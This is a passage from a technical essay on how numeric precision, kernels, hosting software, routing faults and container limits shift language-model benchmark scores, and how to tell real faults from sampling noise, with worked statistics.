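Averaging *n* runs divides the sampling noise by √*n*. The maximum noise, which would occur if every answer were a coin flip, is therefore 9.13 / √16 = 2.28 points for 16 runs and 9.13 / √64 = 1.14 points for 64. Every figure in the table is below the maximum for its number of runs. For the first model, the 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured would shrink to about 1.6 points with 16 runs and 0.8 with 64. Sampling noise alone could therefore produce spreads as large as those in the first row.

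Scores also vary under FP32, even though its rounding differences are tiny. For the first model at 64 runs, the FP32 spread is twice the BF16 spread. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small test and sampling dynamics, which is reasonable, but the same explanation could apply to the BF16 figures.

The difficulty is that two quantities contribute to each number in the table:

variance across configurations = *s*² + σ² / *n*.

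Here σ is the sampling noise of a single run, and *s* is the spread that would remain if every configuration had unlimited runs. Only *s* is a lasting effect of configuration on the average. The experiment gives one average per configuration, so it measures only the combined effect of σ and *s*. To separate them, researchers would need to keep the configuration fixed and repeat the whole set of runs with new seeds. If the averages from those repeats varied as much as the averages across configurations, *s* would be close to zero.

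Using the same seeds in every configuration doesn't keep sampling noise out of BF16 comparisons. With matching seeds and exact arithmetic, all the configurations would produce the same texts. Qwen2.5-7B came close to this in FP32, scoring 11.46% over 16 runs in all six configurations. In BF16, a rounding difference flips a token and the rest of the answer becomes a new draw. The configuration causes the resulting change in score, but that change is about as large as ordinary sampling noise.

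Something other than rounding also seems to have affected the FP32 scores of Llama-3.1-8B. Over 16 runs, the model scored 5.00%, 5.42% and 3.75% with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 on two GPUs, and the scores were the same on four GPUs. If rounding had caused the differences, changing the number of GPUs should have changed the scores too. It seems more likely that the batch size affected which random numbers each request received, as it can on some servers.

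The results on MATH500, with four runs per configuration, fit the paper's claim better. All four models varied more in BF16 than in FP32, for example by 0.32 points against 0.10 for the Qwen-based reasoning model. Readers can't check this for Qwen2.5-7B, because its individual BF16 scores are a copy of another model's. The same pattern would also appear if FP32 runs mostly repeated the same draws while BF16 runs produced new ones. The results therefore don't show that BF16 is noisier than fresh sampling, so they don't show that a BF16 average needs more runs to be equally precise.

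There is also no good evidence that BF16, the coarser format, lowers average accuracy. Over all six configurations at 64 runs, the Qwen-based reasoning model averaged 54.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 54.4% in FP32, while the Llama-based one averaged 42.7% in BF16 and 43.9% in FP32. On MATH500, the Llama-based model scored higher in BF16 (84.8%) than in FP32 (83.8%).

### Changing only the format or only the kernel

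Yuan and colleagues compared machines within each number format, but other researchers have kept the machine fixed and changed one part of the calculation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU, with greedy decoding and at most 256 tokens per answer. Across models of 1.1 to 7 billion weights, 49% to 100% of the prompts produced different text in the two formats. Repeated runs within one format matched exactly, so the differences came from the configuration rather than from nondeterminism.

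BF16 seems to cause most of the disagreement. In the smallest model, TinyLlama-1.1B, BF16 and FP16 agreed on only 41% of texts for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In a separate test on another type of GPU, FP16 and FP32 agreed on 88%.

Du and colleagues also counted changes in individual marks, which can cancel out in an overall score. On 100 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 right in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but nine problems were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 marks changed. If each change was equally likely to favor either format, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4 problems. The one-point gap was therefore partly luck, and another 100 problems of the same kind could easily have shown a gap of four or five points.

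Having 19% of marks change is probably high for a model in normal use. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B a bare prompt without the chat format it was trained on, and it got just over a quarter of the problems right. Llama-3.2-3B, tested with its own chat format, got 66% right, and only 2% of its marks changed. The two tests differ in both model and prompt, so they don't show which of these explains the gap.

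On programming problems, too, pass/fail results changed less often than the text of the answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs both passed or both failed on 160 of the problems. Programs can differ in their variable names or comments and still do the same thing. Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times over-represented among the flipped tokens, and since a single wrong digit can make a calculation wrong, this may partly explain why the mathematics marks changed more often.

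Changing a single kernel can alter about as many generated texts as changing the number format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched Qwen3-8B between two libraries of attention kernels, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and changed nothing else. On 256 GSM8K problems, 55% of the texts changed, compared with fewer than 1% when Verma repeated the test with the same kernels. The same switch changed 39% of texts from Llama-3.1-8B and 43% from Mistral-7B.

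Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 90.2% with one library and 92.6% with the other, a difference of six problems. Verma rightly does not treat this as evidence that one library is better. If 20 answers had switched between right and wrong at random, a net change of six would be unremarkable. The experiment shows that the texts and the score of one run changed, but detecting a shift in the average would take many more runs.

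Controlled measurements on larger models are scarce. Du and colleagues tested one model with 12 billion weights but examined only the text it produced. Verma sent one prompt to several models in five different batches and repeated this five times. Qwen3-8B always gave the same text, Qwen3-14B and the 30-billion-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two different texts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave an average of 3.8. These counts come from one prompt and don't measure accuracy. They are also unstable, since an earlier sweep found two texts for Qwen3-8B and four for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

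### The same test on different clusters

Hochlehnert and colleagues came closer to measuring a shift in the average score. They ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and amounts of memory, using random sampling and a standard set of software. On AIME 2024, scores differed between clusters by up to 6 points for the Qwen-based reasoning model and up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B, a smaller reasoning model. Their standard procedure for this test averaged ten seeds, so a single unlucky run can't explain the gaps.

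However, averages of ten runs are still noisy on 30 problems. With a standard deviation of 6.3 points per run, each average has a standard deviation of about 6.3 / √10, or 2.0 points. The highest and lowest of five such averages would typically be 4.6 points apart even if all the clusters were equivalent. The observed gap of 6 points is not much larger.

The 8-point gap is harder to explain by chance. In the same paper, three versions of OpenRS had standard deviations between 4.6 and 7.7 points per run, which would typically produce gaps of 3.4 to 5.7 points between five clusters. The 8-point gap may reflect a real difference in average accuracy, but it is also the largest gap the researchers report, and they would need many more seeds to confirm that the difference is real.

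*Cross-Platform Evaluation of Reasoning Capabilities in Foundation Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that the quality of a model's reasoning does not depend on the hardware. It reports differences of less than 3% between a supercomputer, a university cluster and a commercial cloud service. The comparison used consistent serving settings, and the paper notes that different software versions can affect scores. The two studies need not conflict, because noise alone could account for most of what Hochlehnert and colleagues saw. Still, agreement to within 3% is not enough to rank two models that are one or two points apart.

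Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, on a single GPU. One model averaged 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both, but S1.1-7B averaged 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. The researchers call such differences "generally small (1–2pp)", although this one is 4.5 points. It could be noise, since each average covers only three seeds. Evaluation programs can also differ in how they word the prompt and extract the answer, so a difference between their scores can't be attributed to rounding.

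### Repeated runs of hosted models

People who use a model through a company's servers can't choose the runtime configuration. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the variation these users see. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks. They ran each model on each task ten times with example questions in the prompt and ten times without, always at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

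On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 points. The text of the responses varied much more than the chosen answers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o did not produce the same text all ten times on any of 100 college mathematics questions, but it chose the same answer all ten times on half of them.

The abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, both of which combine results from ten runs. Atil and colleagues counted a question as correct in the best possible score if the model got it right in any run, and as wrong in the worst possible score if the model got it wrong in any run. On college mathematics, Mixtral-8x7B's best possible score was 75% and its worst was 3%, while its median score over the actual runs was 31.5%.

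No run scored 75% or 3%, and the method behind those figures can be misleading. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its ten runs will score around 50%, and the best will typically beat the worst by about 15 points. The best possible score, which counts a question as correct if any run got it right, would be 99.9%. The worst possible score, which counts it only if every run got it right, would be 0.1%. The 15-point gap between actual runs is a fair description of what a user might see, but it is also about as large as the typical gap in this coin-flip example.

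Atil and colleagues could not see how the companies ran the models, so their results can't be attributed to rounding or any other single cause. Two further tests suggest that the variation came from the servers. The smaller Llama 3 model gave identical results every time when the researchers ran it on their own GPUs without speed optimisations. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 also varied less than the ordinary one, and they suspect this was because no other customers' requests shared its batches.

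## How hosting software changes the scores of the same model

The effects of rounding on a score mostly cancel over enough questions. But the software that runs a model can also make every answer slightly worse, or a few answers much worse. That lowers the average score, and repeating the test doesn't correct it.

The effect is easiest to see in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Of the 29 companies that Li, He and colleagues (2026) tracked in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 23 sold access to DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. Each host chooses its own hardware, number format, serving program and limits, but they all sell the result under the same model name.

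### Compressed weights and caches

Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values, while a four-bit weight can take only 16, usually multiplied by a scale shared by a small group of weights. At four bits, a model with 32 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory instead of 64, so it runs on fewer GPUs and costs less to serve.

Quantisation rounds each weight to an allowed value once, before the model answers anything, so the rounding error is the same in every run. If this error makes the model worse at long calculations, every repeat of a mathematics test will show the loss. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei et al., 2026) cites earlier measurements in which eight-bit and four-bit versions of models lost 2 to 8 points of accuracy.

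Hosts can also compress the cache of earlier tokens' results, which does the most damage in long answers. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes Moonshot AI's test for companies that host its Kimi models. The test includes AIME 2025 problems with up to 98,304 tokens per answer, because long outputs reveal cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with much of the model already in a four-bit format, so a host that uses that format is running the model as the developer intended, while a host that compresses it further is not. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran AIME 2025 on gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of 11 hosts. Willison (2025) reports in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed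 models, had 36.7%. CompactifAI had advertised that its compressed models keep their original accuracy. Compression seems the likely cause of the low score, but nobody seems to have published a diagnosis.

### Chat templates and tool-call parsers

A chat model receives one string of text. A chat template builds that string from the user's messages and adds markers that show where each turn begins and ends. If two hosts use different templates, the model gets different prompts from the same messages.

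Masoudian and colleagues ran three small models in five programs on one GPU, using greedy decoding and six benchmarks. Their baseline was Hugging Face's Transformers library, called directly. The table gives the average absolute difference from this baseline, in points, over 14 measures that they put on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Program | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers pipeline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
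| LangChain | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| vLLM | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Ollama | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

LangChain used the same weights and engine as the baseline and differed only in how it handled the prompt, yet the Llama model's scores changed by 4.9 points. Ollama uses its own prompt template and its own converted copy of the weights, so either could have caused its 5.5-point change.

Masoudian and colleagues attribute the 2.5-point difference for vLLM and Qwen to rounding in vLLM's kernels. That seems doubtful, because rounding should raise and lower scores about equally, and the difference was statistically significant on 10 of 11 measures in tests that detect changes going more one way than the other. A setting that wasn't matched across the hosting software would better explain the result. Their sampling experiments fixed the repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens,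 but they don't list it among their settings for greedy decoding.

Tool calls also depend on a parser in the serving program. A model calls a tool, such as a web search, by writing text in a special format, which the parser turns into a request. If the parser rejects the text, the benchmark records a failed call or no call, even when the model chose the right tool.

Both kinds of fault affected Kimi K2 when an engineer ran it on vLLM. The test sends 4,000 fixed requests and counts valid tool calls. Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 and the vLLM server 218, as vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts. The engineer found three causes:

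- Kimi's template needed an option that ends the prompt with a marker opening the model's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the options that the template's code explicitly declared, and this one was undeclared. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template copied the list's programming notation into the prompt.
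- The parser expected every tool call to have an identifier in one exact pattern. When the model left out a prefix, the parser threw away the whole call.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). The model still made over 300 invalid calls, some of them to tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose. It also rewrites old identifiers into the expected pattern before the model reads them. Part of the official score therefore comes from Moonshot's software, so a host could run the published weights perfectly and still score lower.

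### Output limits, reasoning effort and sampling defaults

If a host caps the length of an answer, a reasoning model may run out of tokens before it reaches a conclusion, and the grader marks the question wrong. The cap lowers scores most on hard questions, which need the longest reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 250 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the hosts with the tightest caps scored at most half as much as a reference copy of the model.

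Hosts can also shorten a model's reasoning without cutting it off. Users of gpt-oss-120b can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. In the August 2025 comparison, Microsoft's Azure scored a median of 80.0% because its old version of vLLM ignored this setting and ran requests for high effort at medium. Microsoft updated the software, and by August 20 Azure scored 93.3%, the same as the leading hosts.

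Sampling settings have a similar effect. Temperature controls how readily the model picks less probable tokens, and top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. If a request omits these settings, the serving program uses its own defaults. Moonshot traced a significant portion of the odd scores for its Kimi K2 Thinking model to wrong sampling settings. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model is reasoning.

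In the experiment by Masoudian and colleagues, the Transformers pipeline matched the baseline exactly under greedy decoding. When each program used its own defaults, the pipeline differed significantly from the baseline in 19 of 33 comparisons. The researchers estimate that roughly 39% of the variability under default settings comes from the programs themselves, and the rest from sampling noise and mismatched defaults. The experiment used only three small models, one of which was hardly affected by the choice of program, so the 39% may not hold for other models.

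### Faults in routing and token selection

A large service also has to decide which server handles each request. In August and September 2025, three faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse. The company's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), traced one of them to routing. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for a much longer context window. A routine load-balancing change later increased the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31.

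The effect on an average score is the share of requests affected multiplied by the average loss on each. If misrouting made a right answer 20 percentage points less likely, the average would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. Few benchmarks could detect a 0.16-point drop. Misrouting also affected some users more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

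The second fault came from a wrong setting on TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors.

The third problem began with a rounding error that Anthropic's engineers noticed in 2024. A server sometimes dropped the most probable token because steps running in BF16 and FP32 could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a different fault in a fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

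Anthropic rolled back the changes, corrected the routing and replaced the approximate routine with an exact one. It published the share of requests affected but not how much accuracy was lost, so outsiders cannot tell how far any benchmark score moved.

In spring 2026, changes to the product around the model caused a similar episode. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write briefly that lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The instruction is a change of prompt rather than runtime configuration, but someone who sees only a falling score can't tell the difference. None of the three affected the API, through which programs call the model directly, so a researcher testing through the API would have missed the decline that Claude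 Code users experienced.

### Telling a fault from noise

The most direct way to check a host is to compare its scores with those of the official weights run on a known setup. Artificial Analysis runs this reference with the developer's recommended settings and publishes the commands it used. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it runs the same three tests on each host and the reference: 500 tool-calling tasks three times, 250 hard questions ten times, and 25 questions about long documents 25 times. It reports the host's score as a percentage of the reference's, with a 95% interval that accounts for noise in both.

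In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts with scores from 78% to 104% of the reference, ten of them at 97% or above. The tests overweight difficult items, so a score of 78% doesn't mean that a typical user loses 22% of the right answers. With 15 hosts and 95% confidence intervals, roughly one host could look different from the reference by chance.

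For Azure in 2025, chance is easy to rule out. If errors on the 30 AIME problems are independent, one run has a standard deviation of at most

√(0.933 × 0.067 / 30) ≈ 4.6 points

for a host that averages 93.3%, and 7.3 points for one that averages 80%. With 32 runs each, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points at most. The gap was 13.3 points. Medians, which the comparison used, are somewhat noisier than averages, but not nearly enough to matter here.

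A second sign of a fault is that the same host falls behind on unrelated tests. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's Bedrock service trailed the best host by 6.3 points on science questions, 10 on AIME and 4.9 on following instructions. Chance could explain why a different host came first on each test, if several good hosts were equally accurate, but it is much less likely to explain why Bedrock trailed on all three.

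Tests with fixed prompts can compare behaviour as well as scores. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of Moonshot's tool-calling test, sends a host the same conversations that Moonshot used and compares how each response ends and what its tool calls contain. Two correct servers won't match perfectly. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 tool calls for Kimi K2 Thinking on one of the company's own services and 1,984 on another, so a gap of that size at another host wouldn't be a reason for concern.

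Artificial Analysis found that the lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many output tokens as the reference, which suggests that output limits or reduced effort lowered their scores. On tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b hosts scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference, because of differences in how hosts parsed and formatted the calls.

Token probabilities give more information than marks because a long answer has thousands of them but gets only one mark. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this for hosts that return only text. For each prompt, the auditor collects one response from the host and several from a trusted copy of the model, then uses the trusted copy's logits to rank the host's response among the trusted ones. With 99 trusted responses, a response from the same model is equally likely to take any of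 100 places. If the host's responses cluster at one end of the ranking over many prompts, the host is running something else. The researchers tried the test on a host that secretly answers some requests with a four-bit version of the model.

A dishonest host could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that statistical tests on text alone work against some of these tricks but fail against others, and that token probabilities give stronger guarantees when a host reveals them.

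These results can go out of date. On August 20, 2025, Amazon and Google Vertex had the two lowest AIME scores for gpt-oss-120b. In the November 2026 list, which uses other tests, Amazon was first and Google Vertex last. Tracking scores over time can link a drop to a software update, but only if the test is sensitive enough. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company has since begun running evaluations continuously on the servers its customers use.

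### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside the company has a reference copy of a closed model. A researcher sees only the model's name, the text and sometimes token probabilities, and cannot see the number format, the kernels, the other requests in the batch, any hidden instructions or which server was used. Even Anthropic's engineers, who had access to most of this information, took a month to fix the routing fault.

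This makes it hard to say why a published result can't be reproduced. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those were usable. The researchers repeated each of these five studies 15 to 30 times, and reproduced two in part and none completely.

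Most of that failure was unrelated to runtime configuration. The other 64 studies dropped out before any comparison of scores, mainly because code or data were missing or incomplete. Some of the code called models that OpenAI had since withdrawn.

Even for the five studies that ran, other explanations need to be considered before hosting software. One study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly, but the best of 15 new runs reached 56%. Run-to-run noise can't explain a gap that large. The original article didn't specify the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. For two other studies, they used a version of GPT-3.5 that was, or may have been, newer than the original. One of these studies also didn't include its evaluation code, so they reconstructed it.

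Ordinary variation between runs was large in one of the partly reproduced studies, which was about finding security flaws in code. Under one prompt, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs. The published 75.2% falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that many other figures would too. Results were much steadier in the other partly reproduced study, which was about a program that interprets computer logs. Of its 32 published scores, 25 fell within the range of the new runs, and several of the rest missed it by less than 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1.

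The effect of OpenAI's serving software on these results is unknown. OpenAI says it doesn't change a pinned version, one that users select by date, in ways that affect the output. Angermeir and colleagues could not check this because too few of the original studies recorded which version they used.

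## When the test machine is part of the task

The software that hosts a model can change what the model writes. An agentic benchmark adds a second computer to run the model's programs, and the limits on that computer can also change the score.

### How a task runs

Terminal-Bench tests models on command-line tasks such as compiling code, training a small model or configuring a system. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025 together with Harbor, a program that runs the tests (Merrill and Shaw, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, 2025). It has 89 tasks, each consisting of a written instruction, a container, tests that check the result, and a sample solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). A container is an isolated workspace with its own files and software, and many containers can share one physical machine.

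A program called a harness sends the model the instruction, runs the model's command in the container, and sends back the output. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps, until the model finishes or runs out of time. The tests then check the state of the container. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues point out in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) that installing software, waiting for the model's server and retrying failed requests all count against the same time limit as solving the problem.

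A settings file sets the container's resources and time limit. The sample file in Harbor's documentation allows one CPU, about 2 gigabytes of memory, 10 gigabytes of storage and 120 seconds, with internet access enabled.

The memory figure in such a file can be either a guarantee, the amount the system reserves for the container, or a limit, the most the container may use. Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers across a cluster, uses the guarantee to choose a machine with enough room, according to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*. If a task needs 4 gigabytes and both the guarantee and the limit are 4, a brief spike to 4.1 can end the attempt. If the guarantee stays at 4 but the limit is 12, the spike does no harm.

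*Container resource limits*, from Kubernetes on AWS, explains that the operating system kills a program that hits its memory limit, while a CPU limit only restricts how much processor time the program gets. An attempt that runs short of memory therefore stops suddenly, while one that runs short of CPU slows down and may run out of time.

Harbor can apply the same resource figure as a guarantee, as a limit, as both, or not at all. Harbor's *Managing Resources* says that the default depends on which company or system provides the containers. Inspect, another program for running evaluations, can run tasks written for Harbor, but Meridian Labs' *Task Format* says that it ignores their time limit for the agent. Two laboratories running the same task files can therefore test their models with different resources and time limits.

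### Anthropic's six resource settings

Anthropic ran into this problem when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster treated each task's recommended resources as both a guarantee and a limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

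In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and varied only the resources. The six settings ranged from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no cap. Infrastructure errors are attempts that end because the container fails.

| Change in resources | Infrastructure errors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict to three times the recommended figures | 5.8% to 2.1% (p < 0.001) | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
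| Three times to uncapped | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| Strict to uncapped | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Anthropic interprets this as two effects. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra headroom prevents crashes but hardly improves the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent can use methods that were impossible under the lower limits, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

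One task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, which describes how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory.

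The error counts support Anthropic's explanation for the larger settings. Errors fell by 1.6 percentage points between three times the recommended resources and no cap, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had passed, those attempts would explain only 1.6 points of the increase. The rest must have come from attempts that hadn't crashed under the lower limit, or from chance.

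The change in the effect at three times the recommended resources is less certain. A p-value of 0.40 doesn't mean that the score stayed the same between the strict setting and three times. The published figures imply a rise of about 2 points. If Anthropic used an ordinary two-sided test, the standard error of that difference was about 2.4 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 7. With the same standard error, the further rise of almost 4 points wouldn't be significant on its own either, and Anthropic gives no p-value for it. A steady climb across all six settings would also fit the scores. The case for two effects depends more on the error counts and on what Anthropic saw in individual tasks.

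The full 6-point gap is better established, and it is larger than the gap between the top five entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard in mid-2026, which were within 5.2 points of each other. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied. It did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in public software projects. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and agents scored 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. One would expect a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources.

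Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, though it did not measure the effect. Its model servers may respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, which is a plausible cause because slow replies use up an agent's time. Gupta and colleagues saw something similar in their logs. They also found that tasks running on the same machine shared its network bandwidth, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs.

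### Fixing an error or making the test easier

A higher score under generous limits could mean that the benchmark has become more accurate or that it has become easier. When Terminal-Bench's maintainers reviewed version 2.0, they found eight tasks whose resource limits were too low for at least one valid approach to finish consistently, and in some cases that approach could be the sample solution itself. Raising a limit that sometimes stops the sample solution makes the benchmark more accurate.

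The Bayesian-network task is different because it can be solved with few resources. A strict resource limit favours models that write economical code, while a generous one also gives credit to models that use heavy tools. Both scores are valid, and which is more useful depends on where the model will run. Someone choosing a model for small, cheap machines might reasonably want the strict limit, but a developer whose agents work on large servers would learn more from the generous one.

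Anthropic suggests setting the gap between the guaranteed memory and the kill limit so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It considers a limit of three times the guarantee reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0. But noise depends on the number of attempts. With few attempts, even a large difference would fall within the noise, so almost any limit would pass. The rule works only if the designers first decide how large a difference they will accept and then run enough attempts to detect it.

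Terminal-Bench's maintainers already treated time as part of a task's difficulty in 2025. That September, they removed a top-scoring entry by OpenBlock Labs, which had given its agent 30 minutes for every task when most tasks allowed five. The 30-minute limit was longer than the official one on 75 tasks, shorter on three and the same on two, according to *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). OpenBlock soon submitted new results with the correct limits and returned to first place.

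### Models with different habits

If looser limits raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. Gupta and colleagues tested 13 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the benchmark's memory and time limits and again without them. They ran all 89 tasks five times under each condition, using their own harness. These are the results for seven of the models.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain (points) |
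|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 72.4% | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7% | 74.2% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.3 scored highest of the 13 models with the limits, and Opus 4.6 scored highest without them. GPT-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.2-codex with the limits and about 1 point ahead without them. Most of these scores have 95% intervals of about ±4 points, so chance could explain any single change of order. But the gains from removing the limits differ so much between models that the limits could easily affect a close ranking.

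Gupta and colleagues describe the typical gain as 5 to 10 points. The 13 models gained 5.6 points on average, and six gained less than 5. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits, including one to build the game Doom for another type of processor and two to train models. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so five tasks that change from always failing to always passing would add 5.6 points. The weakest models may have gained little because they couldn't solve these tasks even with unlimited time.

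The experiment removed the time and memory limits together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The comparison with Anthropic's 6 points is therefore only rough.

### What happens to an attempt that crashes

Researchers also have to decide how to score an attempt that the machine cut short. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the model, whether the agent or the infrastructure caused it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, scores an attempt as usual if the agent's own programs ran out of memory, but excludes attempts that an outside failure interrupted. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, repeats attempts after infrastructure errors such as container crashes.

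The way crashes are handled can move a score by several points. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 60 pass, 34 fail and 6 crash. Counting the crashes as failures gives 60%. Leaving them out gives 60/94, or 63.8%. Repeating the crashed attempts also gives about 63.8% if the new attempts pass as often as the others.

Excluding or repeating a crashed run is fair when the agent didn't cause the crash. If the agent crashed the container by installing too much software, repeating the run gives it another chance to choose an approach that needs less software, which an agent that failed in some other way doesn't get. *Accelerate Bench* avoids this by separating crashes the agent caused from those it didn't, although someone then has to use the logs to tell them apart.

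### Ten runs on an unchanged setup

Agentic scores vary considerably even when the resources stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two harnesses and two sampling temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked SWE-bench tasks. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all the tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

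DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 34.4% with one harness. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The same agent with the same settings therefore both succeeded and failed on about 37% of the tasks.

The configuration stayed the same within each set of ten runs, so configuration changes account for none of the 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation has at least three possible sources: the random choice of tokens, rounding differences on the model's server, and differences in the container, such as how long a command takes. Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure these separately.

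Setting the temperature to 0 removed the random choice of tokens but didn't shrink the spread. Qwen3-32B with one of the harnesses still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Random sampling may still have an effect at normal temperatures, because one remaining source may be enough to produce nearly the whole spread, as in the training experiments by Summers and Dinneen. Using temperature 0 for repeatability can also lower scores. With the other harness, it cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

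At temperature 0, two attempts by DeepSWE-preview typically first differed at token 56. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at a task from Django, a web programming library, had the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, added code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

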